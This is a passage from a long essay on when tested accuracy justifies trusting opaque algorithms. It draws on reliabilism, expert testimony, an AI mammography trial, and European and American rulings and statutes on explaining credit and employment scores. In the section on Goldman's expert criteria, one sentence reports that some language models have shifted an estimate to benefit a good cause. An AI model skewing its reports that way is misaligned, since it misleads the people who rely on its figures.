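On an older view, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* traces back at least to Descartes, people are justified in believing something only if they can give reasons for it. Reliabilists reply that people can be asked to support each reason with another, so the reasons must go on forever, run in a circle or stop somewhere. Reliabilists hold that the reasons can stop at a process such as eyesight, which is reliable whether or not anyone can defend it.

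In 1990 another American philosopher, Keith Lehrer, imagined a Mr Truetemp. Without telling him, a surgeon implants a device that measures the temperature through a tiny sensor on his scalp and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He thinks that it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit, and it is. He has no idea where the thought came from and has never checked such thoughts against a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp does not know the temperature, because he has no grounds for trusting these thoughts. A strict reliabilist has to say that his belief is justified, since the device is hardly ever wrong.

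Olsson's *Reliabilism* lists the case among the standard objections, next to a similar one about a clairvoyant. Some reliabilists have adjusted the theory in response to the clairvoyant case. Goldman suggested that people judge a belief by whether its source resembles those they have already found reliable, and clairvoyance resembles sources they distrust. Jack Lyons added the condition that beliefs not based on inference must come from a system that developed through learning and inborn tendencies, which would also exclude an implant.

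Suppose Truetemp's wife writes down his temperature thoughts for a year beside the readings of a garden thermometer, and the two always match. He still knows nothing about the device, but he has a good reason to trust his next thought, and both sides can accept that reason. A lender with an accurate but untested program is like Truetemp before his wife kept the record. The program may be reliable, but the lender has no evidence of that to show a court or an applicant. For a lender that must answer to others, the quality of its test record therefore matters more than who is right about Truetemp.

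### Judging an expert without being one

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. All five have some equivalent for a model, but they are not equally useful.

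A novice can seldom tell whether an expert's premises are true. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which is modest evidence that the first knows more. Speed and polish are weaker evidence, because a witness can be coached to show both. A credit-scoring model produces no arguments to compare. A language model can produce fluent arguments for a right or a wrong answer, so its fluency is little help.

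Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert says "yes" 80% of the time when the true answer is yes and 20% of the time when it is no. If the novice starts with even odds, one "yes" raises the probability to 80%. A second, fully independent "yes" raises it to 94%, but a "yes" from someone who copies the first expert leaves it at 80%. Goldman shows that partial copying can have the same effect. A colleague who repeats the first expert's view only 40% of the time adds nothing if he is just as likely to repeat it when it is false as when it is true. Three credit models may likewise agree because they learned from the same faulty records.

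Regulators and auditors appraise models, as third parties appraise doctors. Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement between its holder and whoever awarded it, so its value depends on what the awarder knows. Likewise, a model's certificate is no stronger evidence of reliability than the tests it was based on.

Evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest for a novice to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A buyer has similar reason to be cautious about accuracy figures from the company that sells a model. A credit model has no money at stake, although some language models have shifted an estimate to benefit a good cause.

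Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence about which expert to trust. For example, only specialists can now assess a prediction that a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can check it by looking up. If someone's predictions keep coming true, and each had many possible answers, luck is an unlikely explanation. Jurors can rarely check an expert witness's record. A model's record is easier to obtain, because a tester can run the model on thousands of old cases if their outcomes are known.

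Critics of Goldman object that a novice needs expertise to apply these criteria well. She would have to know which experts are independent and which of their past questions were hard. A buyer faces the same problem when a seller advertises a model as 95% accurate. The buyer needs to know whom the seller tested it on, what counted as an error, and how well a simpler method would have done.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

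The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, tested accuracy matters more than explanation. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* gives two of his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, though researchers still cannot explain its effect. Medical science is much less complete than structural engineering, in which an engineer can usually say why a bridge will stand.

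Medical theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, the removal of the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. Researchers hoped high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would prevent lung cancer. They stopped one trial early because high-risk people who took the supplements developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate.

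London concludes that patients may die if hospitals choose a less accurate program because people can understand it. But he would let hospitals use an opaque program only for the exact task it has been tested on. He also wants tests on data from varied settings, trials against normal care, and further checks once the program is in use.

*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, and calls London's point the best objection to this view. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports another reply, which disputes the comparison with drugs on the grounds that a drug's effect often carries over from a trial to ordinary practice, whereas a model may perform much worse even at another hospital in the same city. London's conditions partly meet this objection, but they make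 relying on a record more expensive, because hospitals have to keep testing.

*“Just” accuracy?* agrees with London that doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works, but argues that fairness requires explanations when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. Someone who takes an aspirin mainly wants the headache to stop, but a patient who loses a hospital bed to someone else can reasonably ask why the other patient came first, and a record of accurate predictions does not explain why.

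### What a randomised trial can establish

A Swedish trial of breast screening is a good example of the testing that London wants. The trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the AI group, a program helped radiologists detect cancers and determined whether one or two radiologists would read the X-rays. The trial therefore tested radiologists working with a program, not the program alone. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group.

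| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

If both methods detected cancer equally well, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 80.5% and 73.8% only about 3% of the time. The evidence on interval cancers is much weaker. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 41% of the time. The researchers aimed to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher, and they did, because their results were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher.

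Researchers can attribute the better detection to the new method because they assigned women to the two groups at random. Women with dense breasts or a family history of cancer were equally likely to be in either group, as were women who differed in ways nobody measured. If researchers had instead compared clinics that use AI with clinics that do not, the AI clinics might have had better radiologists or different patients. With random groups of this size, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the screening method. This argument does not require knowing what the program looks for in an X-ray.

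A cancer charity and public bodies funded the trial, which is reassuring on Goldman's test of interests. But the result applies to this combination of program, radiologists and patients. Because the trial does not show why detection improved, a hospital with different equipment or patients has less evidence for predicting its own results.

### Why a high score is not enough

The trial's figures also show that the percentage of correct answers can be a poor measure. They imply that about 8 of every 1,000 women in the AI group had cancer. Screening found about six of them and wrongly flagged about 15 healthy women, so it gave the correct answer for roughly 98.4% of the women. A program that cleared everybody would give the correct answer for about 99.2% but find no cancer.

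Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, proposes a version of reliabilism for algorithms that does not depend on a single score. In computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable system produced it. Reliable here means that the system would usually be right across an appropriate range of cases, so past successes are only evidence of reliability. Durán looks for further evidence outside the algorithm's inner workings and sorts it into three types:

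- technical performance, such as error rates and results on unfamiliar data
- scientific practice, including whether the system uses sound concepts and expert knowledge
- the judgement of wider communities, for example whether other researchers can replicate the results

He compares this to trust in a microscope, which rests on the laws of optics, the observer's skill and a scientific community that can challenge what the observer reports.

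Durán's main example is a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, and the network scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of criminals from non-criminals and 0.5 means guessing. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and facial features alone cannot justify believing that someone is a criminal. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suspected that the network had learned to detect smiles, because the photographs of criminals and non-criminals came from different sources.

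Durán admits that he has no rule for weighing his indicators when they conflict. If a lender's model passes every technical test but economists doubt its assumptions, his theory provides no way to decide whether to believe the model's scores. His verdict on the face classifier also depends on knowing that it used only faces. So even on his account, a lender would have to disclose which features its model uses before outsiders could judge whether those features are relevant to repayment.

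The philosopher Paul Humphreys also objects that an algorithm's worst mistakes should count against it however rare they are. Durán answers this objection in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025). Whatever the objection means for the theory, testers should report different kinds of error separately. A single accuracy figure treats missing a cancer the same as calling a healthy woman back for another examination, though missing a cancer is usually worse.

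### A good average can hide a bad result

Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in the Swedish trial, screening with AI detected 71.1% of cancers in women with extremely dense breasts, compared with 60% without AI. These women had good reason to prefer screening with AI, but one who relied on the overall figure of 80.5% would overestimate how likely it was to detect a cancer she had.

The gap can be much larger. The table shows a hypothetical system that is correct for 90% of 10,000 people but for only 60% of a group of 500.

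| | People | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 8,700 | 800 | 91.6% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

The group is 5% of the people and suffers 20% of the errors. The system could be wrong about all 500 and still keep its 90% average if it was right about 94.7% of everyone else. A random test sample of 1,000 people would contain only about 50 from the group, so the measured accuracy for the group could easily fall between 46% and 74%. Testers would need to include more people from the group, so they would have to suspect a problem first.

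A member of the group might ask whether the system's reliability in her case is 90% or 60%. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any belief comes from a process that people can describe broadly or narrowly, and reliabilists need a way to choose the relevant description. The 60% figure is the better guide here because it is based on more of what is known about her. But she also belongs to narrower groups, such as people of her age and occupation within the 500. If the tester keeps narrowing the description, it eventually fits only her, and there is no record left to consult.

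### When conditions change

A track record shows how well a system worked under the conditions in which the record was collected. In the toy loan, 60% of past borrowers with low incomes and low debts repaid, so the lender approves such people. If rents rise sharply and only 45% of them can now repay, the lender should refuse them under its own threshold of 50, but the table still gives them 60 points. Defaults can take months or years to appear, so the record may look good long after it has stopped being a useful guide.

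The lender can also change the conditions itself. When it refits its model, the new version may decide differently, as in Han's experiment, so the old version's record is no longer direct evidence about it. Applicants may also change their behaviour in response to a rule. If they learn that the lender penalises high debts, some may borrow from relatives instead, which improves their score without making them better able to repay.

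An explanation can help people predict when a system will fail in conditions its record doesn't cover. If Truetemp knew that the sensor was on his scalp, he would know not to trust his thoughts about the weather while standing under a hot shower, even if he had never tested them there. Similarly, a hospital that knows which image features its program relies on can predict that a new scanner may cause errors. Without that knowledge, it has to wait for the errors or run new tests.

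### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant can't learn of the mistake from her repayments, because she never gets the loan. The Swedish researchers could largely avoid this problem because doctors often later find cancers that screening missed, and the trial counted those cancers.

Suppose 400 people apply to the toy lender, 100 for each cell of the table. It approves 300, of whom 210 repay. The next table shows two possibilities for the 100 it refuses.

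| Refused applicants who would have repaid | Record the lender sees | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 210 of 300 repaid | 290 of 400 (72.5%) |
| 60 of 100 | 210 of 300 repaid | 250 of 400 (62.5%) |

The lender sees the same record in both cases, even though most of its refusals in the second are mistakes. A novice can never check the predictions about refused applicants, because they never get a loan to repay. Parole boards have the same problem with prisoners they keep in custody, as do employers with candidates they reject.

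The lender could fill the gap by lending to 100 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse. If 20 repaid, it could be fairly confident that the true repayment rate for such applicants was between 12% and 28%, but it would have to bear the losses from 80 defaults. A cheaper method is to follow refused applicants who borrow elsewhere. But another lender approved those applicants, so they are probably better risks than the rest.

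### What a record means for one person

Even a complete record of how often a system has been right is about other people's cases. In 1977 the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 had paid. Any one spectator is slightly more likely than not to have got in without paying. But most people think a court should not find a spectator liable on this evidence alone, since it counts equally against the 499 who paid. Raising the share of non-payers to 90% makes the inference stronger, but a spectator who did pay could still complain that nobody had looked at what he did.

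This does not rule out statistical decisions. Insurers charge young drivers more because of how other young drivers behave, and many people accept that. Whether a record of being right is enough seems to depend partly on who is harmed by the system's mistakes. A woman who attends breast screening wants the method that finds more cancers, and both the benefits and the risks are mostly hers, so the trial gives her a reason of her own to prefer screening with AI.

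A mistaken refusal harms the applicant, while the lender gains from a policy that is right on average. The record gives the lender a reason to refuse everyone like her, but she cannot use it to show that she is one of the 20 in every 100 who would repay.

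## What courts and statutes require to be explained

The law may require a lender to tell a refused applicant something about her own case, however good the lender's record is. Most rules on automated decisions entitle people to an explanation. In 2017 an American judge went further and held that teachers who risked dismissal over a computed score had to be able to check it. Lawyers disagree about whether any credit rules also require a private lender to justify its decision.

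### Which company owes the explanation

The European Union's main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 prohibits organisations from leaving a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person entirely to a computer, unless an exception applies, such as that person's consent. Article 15 allows someone subject to such a decision to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

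Credit bureaus used to argue that these rules did not cover their scores, because they only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The bank could reply that it did not know how the bureau had calculated the number. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes how customers who were refused credit went back and forth between the two without getting an explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on credit scoring in SCHUFA (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise only the lender would owe the applicant an explanation,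 and it could not give one because SCHUFA holds the necessary information.

The ruling left open how much a bureau has to disclose, according to Mondaq, a legal commentary website. Hubrig adds that refused customers had no obvious way to prove that a bank had relied on the score, since they could not see the bank's files. A case from Austria resolved the disclosure question, and German judges later took up the question of proof.

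### The ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract that cost €10 a month because an automated check by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. But the data the bureau disclosed to her indicated very good credit, according to heise online's *ECJ*, so she could not tell why the operator had refused her.

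CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute went to court. The court held in a final judgment that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by neither giving her meaningful information about the logic nor properly explaining why it could not. The bureau still disclosed nothing more, so CK asked a court in Vienna to enforce the judgment. That court first needed to know what the bureau had to disclose, so it asked the CJEU.

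The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 (C-203/22). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) sets out the reasoning. The judges found that "meaningful" has different shades of meaning across the GDPR's language versions and treated these as complementary. They read "logic" as covering all the relevant information about how a system uses personal data to reach a result. They also looked to other parts of the GDPR, which require organisations to give information in a concise and intelligible form. Finally, they reasoned that people can hardly use their GDPR rights to give their point of view and challenge an automated decision without knowing how it was made. The Court concluded that CK had a right to an explanation. Scholars had disputed for years whether the GDPR gives such a right, partly because it uses the word "explanation" for it only in its preamble.

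Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that CK could understand which of her data the bureau had used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

For the toy loan, the formula is 20 + 50a + 40b − 30ab, where a is 1 for a high income, b is 1 for low debt, and each is otherwise 0. A lender that sent our applicant only this formula would have disclosed the whole model, but many people would not know how to use it. A complete log of her calculation would not show her what would have changed the result.

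The Court suggested supplying this kind of information through a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* lists this among what a bureau must provide, but the press release presents it as an option. The Court also did not specify that the change should be the smallest one that would work, so a counterfactual that describes a larger change than necessary might be enough.

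The words "actually applied" matter more, because they require a faithful explanation rather than a plausible account of some other procedure. Birch's letter about income and debts would not meet this standard, because Birch's program used only postcodes. If Birch admitted to the postcode rule, it would have explained its decision correctly, and the rule itself would be a matter for discrimination law. The wording is also a problem for lenders that rely on LIME, because LIME describes a simpler model fitted afterwards.

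Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company that claims this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally excluded access that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. CK is not entitled to the algorithm under this procedure, but an authority that receives it could re-run her assessment and might find out why someone with apparently very good credit had failed.

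### SCHUFA wins its appeals

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied both European rulings on 21 October 2026. Four people had asked SCHUFA how it calculated their scores. In 2023 it sent each of them a letter with the data it held and a table of the scores it had passed to companies over the previous twelve months. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, reports that the tables also gave the probability that the person would pay and a risk rating for each type of data, including past payment defaults, recent credit applications and length of credit history.

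The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at these ratings and combined them. In a simplified version of the letter, our applicant would read that her income and her debts were both rated "high risk" and that her probability of repaying was 20%. She would learn that both had counted against her, but not how much, or whether improving one would be enough.

The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose more. The Federal Court of Justice set those judgments aside and sent the cases back. It objected mainly that SCHUFA does not owe this kind of explanation for every score it calculates. A person has a right to one only if the score was decisive for something with significant consequences, such as a company's refusal of a contract, and the Dresden court still had to determine whether this was true of each score.

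Claimants have to prove that the score was decisive, but the judges made this fairly easy. Nicolas (2026) writes in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that claimants at first need to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, so a refused customer no longer needs the bank's internal notes. Hubrig compares this to seeing lightning, hearing thunder and assuming that the two are connected. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges named six appeal courts that had asked consumers for too much proof.

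The written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. SCHUFA argued that this would reveal a protected algorithm, but the judges rejected that as a general defence. They also found that the 2023 letters would not be enough, but left the court in Dresden to decide how detailed a better explanation must be. The claimants must reword two requests that the judges considered too vague.

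The court also doubted that the right covers the old "base score", which SCHUFA calculated only for consumers to see. This follows from its reasoning, because no company could have based a refusal on a score it never received. Oddly, consumers may therefore have the weakest right to understand the score they could most easily look up.

Hubrig welcomes the rule on proof but thinks the rest of the ruling weakens the GDPR. People can now demand a full explanation only after losing a loan or a flat, so they cannot use it to find a mistake beforehand. The wording of Article 15 gives this criticism some support, because it requires information about the logic "at least" in cases covered by Article 22, which makes those cases a minimum. But if people could demand explanations before a decision, a bureau as large as SCHUFA might have to write many individual explanations of scores that never affected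 anybody. A published method, such as SCHUFA's new twelve-criteria score, avoids most of this conflict because people can read it before they apply.

A new German provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. Blasek (2025) summarised an earlier draft, which would have required bureaus to disclose the data they used, who received the scores, and the weights of the most influential criteria. That draft lapsed when the parliamentary term ended, but Blasek thought the law would inevitably move in that direction.

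An explanation may not help a consumer who thinks the score itself is wrong. LG Landshut (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, dismissed a claim for correction, reasoning that a score is a value judgement and so cannot be "incorrect". This is reasonable if the consumer merely disagrees with the assessment, but much less convincing if the bureau has made an arithmetic mistake. A consumer who can't repeat the calculation won't know which has happened.

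### The teachers who could not check their scores

A case in Houston, Texas, centred on mistakes in the arithmetic. The city's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a system that estimated how much each had added to pupils' progress in standardised tests. The district used the scores in deciding whose contracts to end. A software company, SAS, calculated the scores by a method it withheld even from the district as a trade secret. Several teachers and their union sued.

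The district conceded that it did not check the scores itself or pay anyone else to do so. It accepted that a teacher could not recalculate her score from the information she had. It also conceded that it would not promptly correct a mistake it found in one teacher's score, because that would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which could change every other teacher's score.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a teacher's score is the average improvement of her pupils minus the average for all teachers.

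| | Improvement as recorded | Score | Improvement after correction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 4 | −2 | 4 | −1 |
| Teacher B | 6 | 0 | 6 | +1 |
| Teacher C | 8 | +2 | 5 | 0 |

Somebody has typed 8 instead of 5 for Teacher C. Correcting this changes all three scores, and B, who looked average, is now the best of the three. Teacher A could check every record about her own pupils, find no errors, and still have the wrong score. She would need the formula and the data on the other teachers to check her score.

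The American Constitution does not allow a public body to take away someone's protected interest in a job without a fair procedure. The district argued that this did not entitle teachers to enough information to replicate their scores. In May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith did not accept that the information they had received was enough. Without access to the underlying calculations and data, a teacher had no meaningful way to make sure that her score was correct, and a fair procedure should protect her from losing her job by mistake.

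This is a demand for reproduction, in the sense of re-running the whole analysis on the same data. An explanation would not have been enough. The district could have truthfully told Teacher A that her score was low because her pupils had improved less than average, and given her a counterfactual too, without revealing the typing error in somebody else's record. This is consistent with the CJEU's view that a full description of every step is not a good explanation, since a document that is useless to someone like CK, who wanted to understand a result, may be essential to teachers who want to test one.

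The teachers had also argued that the scores measured teaching so poorly that using them was irrational. They were asking the district to justify its choice of measure, and they lost. American courts ask only whether a policy of this kind has some rational connection to a legitimate aim, and Smith noted that this loose standard allows governments to use blunt tools. A teacher therefore had a right to check that the district had calculated her score correctly, but no constitutional right to a good measure.

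Smith did not order SAS to reveal its method. He wrote that when a public body bases such decisions on secret algorithms incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. His ruling allowed this claim to go to trial, but the district settled in October 2017. It agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable, and to pay $237,000 towards the teachers' legal costs. There was therefore no final judgment, and other courts are free to disagree with Smith. The constitutional rule binds only public bodies, so it would not help someone refused by a private lender.

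### What the newer statutes add

Two recent European laws give people a right to an explanation even when a human takes part in the decision. One is Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" system, for instance in recruitment, education or public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the organisation to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". If an employee weighed the system's output against other information, that information would presumably be among the main elements. Article 86 therefore comes closer than the GDPR to requiring organisations to disclose people's motivating reasons.

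Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applied from 2 August 2026, but its start date is now less clear. In 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, but that chapter contains the test for which systems are high-risk, so an organisation could argue that it owes no explanations until that date.

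For loans, the more important law is the Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the credit assessment whenever it involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer does not have to show that a computer made the decision alone, or that a lender drew strongly on a score, so much of what was disputed in the SCHUFA cases no longer has to be settled. Member states had to write the directive into national law by November 2025, but a German parliamentary committee was still reporting on the bill in April 2026 (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026).

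Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because it applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. That is correct for consumer loans, but the directive does not cover CK's phone contract. The GDPR would not cover it either if an employee had actually made the decision and treated the score as one consideration. Article 86 might then be the only one of the three that gave her a right to an explanation.

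American credit law is older and requires less. A lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, so a plausible but false reason is unlawful. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Income" and "debts" might therefore be a lawful answer to our applicant, although it would not tell her that changing either one alone would have been enough.

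In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. It said a lender could not excuse a vague or inaccurate reason by saying its model was hard to understand, or simply pick the closest reason from a standard list. For example, if a lender reduced someone's credit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too general. The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

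The withdrawal removed an interpretation but left the statute and the regulation in place, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. They now have less guidance on how specific those reasons must be, and less cause to expect the federal regulator to take the strict view. State authorities can still act: Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest two months after the withdrawal.

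Colorado has passed a broader law, SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027. It replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, including those about credit, jobs and housing. After an unfavourable decision, the organisation must give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The person can also ask the organisation to correct wrong data and have a human review the decision.

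| Rule | When it applies | What the person can obtain | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Significant decisions made solely by automated means | Which data the system used, and how | Explanation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Explanation |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | The logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing | Explanation, and perhaps justification |
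| American credit law | Refusals of credit, with or without a model | The specific principal reasons | Brief explanation |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Important decisions that a system materially influences | A description of the decision and the system's role | Explanation |
| The Houston ruling | Public employees who may lose their jobs over a score | The means to verify the score | Reproduction |

### Whether credit law requires a justification

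Górski thinks the European rules on credit require more than most companies and courts have assumed. He argues that the "explanation" in Article 18(8) should include a legal justification, and that technical explanations alone create a "regulatory fiction" in which lenders formally comply but consumers learn nothing they can use.

Part of his argument is practical. Engineers developed methods such as SHAP to improve their models, and studies he cites found that lawyers and other lay users did not know how to interpret the results. An average weight can also mislead, because a particular applicant may have failed on her credit history even if income normally accounts for half of a model's decisions.

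Górski also compares a credit score to an expert witness's opinion. A Polish judge may ask for an expert's opinion and will usually follow it, but cannot merely write that the expert has decided the case. The judge has to connect the opinion to the facts and the law. Górski expects a bank that buys a score from a credit bureau to do the same, by setting out the relevant facts, the legal and contractual rules, and an argument from them to the refusal.

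The directive partly supports him, because it requires a lender to explain the "significance and effects" of the processing as well as its logic. European guidelines on the GDPR also support him, since they recommend that an organisation tell people which categories of data it used and why it considers them pertinent. Explaining why the data are pertinent means giving a normative reason. For our applicant, it would mean explaining why high debts are a sensible ground for caution, as well as reporting that they lowered her score.

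Several courts have taken a much narrower view. Górski cites rulings from Amsterdam and Austria that required companies to disclose only the general weights a system gives to different factors, and nothing about the individual case. In other cases, courts held that people need not receive enough information to recalculate a score. Disclosing only general weights is hard to defend since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which entitled CK to know how the bureau had used her own data. But the CJEU described this as a right to an explanation of the procedure, and did not require the bureau to show that the procedure was a good one.

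Principle also favours reading "explanation" in its ordinary sense. Legislators can require good reasons separately when they want them. Article 18(3) of the same directive allows lenders to use only relevant and accurate financial information that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. A lender that scored people by their friends or their taste in music would have to defend that choice under this rule, whatever explanation it gave the applicant. Public bodies also often have to justify their decisions to a court, as in *Chenery* and *Vavilov*. On this view, an applicant gets an explanation so that she can check whether the lender broke one of the other rules.

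Some of Górski's evidence does not favour the broader reading. He credits Berlin's data protection authority with being the first to require a justification for automated decisions. In 2023 that authority fined a bank €300,000 because it refused a credit card to a man with a good SCHUFA score and a high, regular income, and then sent him only general information about its scoring method. The authority wanted the bank to disclose the data, the factors and the grounds for refusal in his particular case. A good explanation would contain all of these, but the bank could have provided them without showing that its grounds were sound.

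A duty to justify would also be risky if lenders could meet it without explaining anything. Górski suggests that a language model could eventually write the justifications from the file and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to keep it accurate. Birch could use such a tool to write an excellent letter about income and debts that doesn't explain its decision. Górski's broad reading includes both technical explanation and justification, which is much safer than justification alone because the lender would have to report what its program did and then defend it.

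The two readings differ most over the lender's threshold. Under both, the lender has to tell our applicant that she scored 20 and needed 50, because otherwise she could not understand how the score affected the decision. Under Górski's, the lender would also have to tell her why it set the threshold at 50. The CJEU has not yet ruled on whether Article 18(8) requires this, and the directive had applied for only two weeks by early December 2026.

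## What it takes to contest a decision and to justify it adequately

An applicant who learns why the lender refused her can use the explanation in two ways. One is recourse, which means changing her situation to get a different decision. If she pays off her debts and applies again, she will score 60 points in the toy table and get the loan. The other is contestation, which means arguing that the lender should not have refused her.

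Recourse and contestation call for different information, as Huang and Grote (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. An applicant seeking recourse needs to know about things she can change, while the most useful facts for contesting a decision are often about things she cannot change. "You would have got an interview if you had been white" is useless as advice but strong evidence of discrimination. A lender loses little by telling an applicant how to become a better customer, but it has good reasons not to help her find its mistakes.

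### The correct, the warranted and the actual decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) compares three decisions to define what counts as a mistake. In the table, p(x) is the true share of people with features x who repay, p̂ is the model's estimate, τ is the lender's threshold, and x̃ is the features as the lender recorded them.

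| Decision | Approve if | For the toy applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | she would repay | Nobody will ever know |
| Warranted by her features | p(x) > τ | Refuse, if the 20% figure and her recorded debts are right |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ | Refuse |

A refusal can be warranted and still incorrect, as it is for the 20 in every 100 similar applicants who would have repaid. It is unwarranted if a bad estimate or a wrong record put the applicant on the wrong side of the threshold.

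These definitions take the lender's aim and threshold as given, so the applicant is only holding the lender to its own rules. Freiesleben and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people settle most such disputes by negotiation, and a lender cannot easily dismiss its own principles. But the definitions don't help an applicant who thinks a threshold of 50 is too strict.

### Why an odd explanation proves so little

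People often check a model for mistakes by comparing its explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 800 German credit records and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. Asking for more money should not improve anyone's chances, so the model has a fault. They prove, however, that even when common sense is right, such a conflict shows only that the model is wrong somewhere among cases like the applicant's, so its decision about her may still be correct.

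The proof for counterfactuals starts with two very similar people who ought to get the same decision, but the model refuses one and approves the other. One of these decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. The table below extends one of the paper's examples. The true chance of repaying rises steadily with a single feature, such as length of employment. The model's estimate rises twice as fast up to the halfway point, then falls. The threshold for approval is 50%.

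| | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Actual decision | Warranted decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Someone similar to Ana | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |
| Ben | 80% | 40% | Refuse | Approve |
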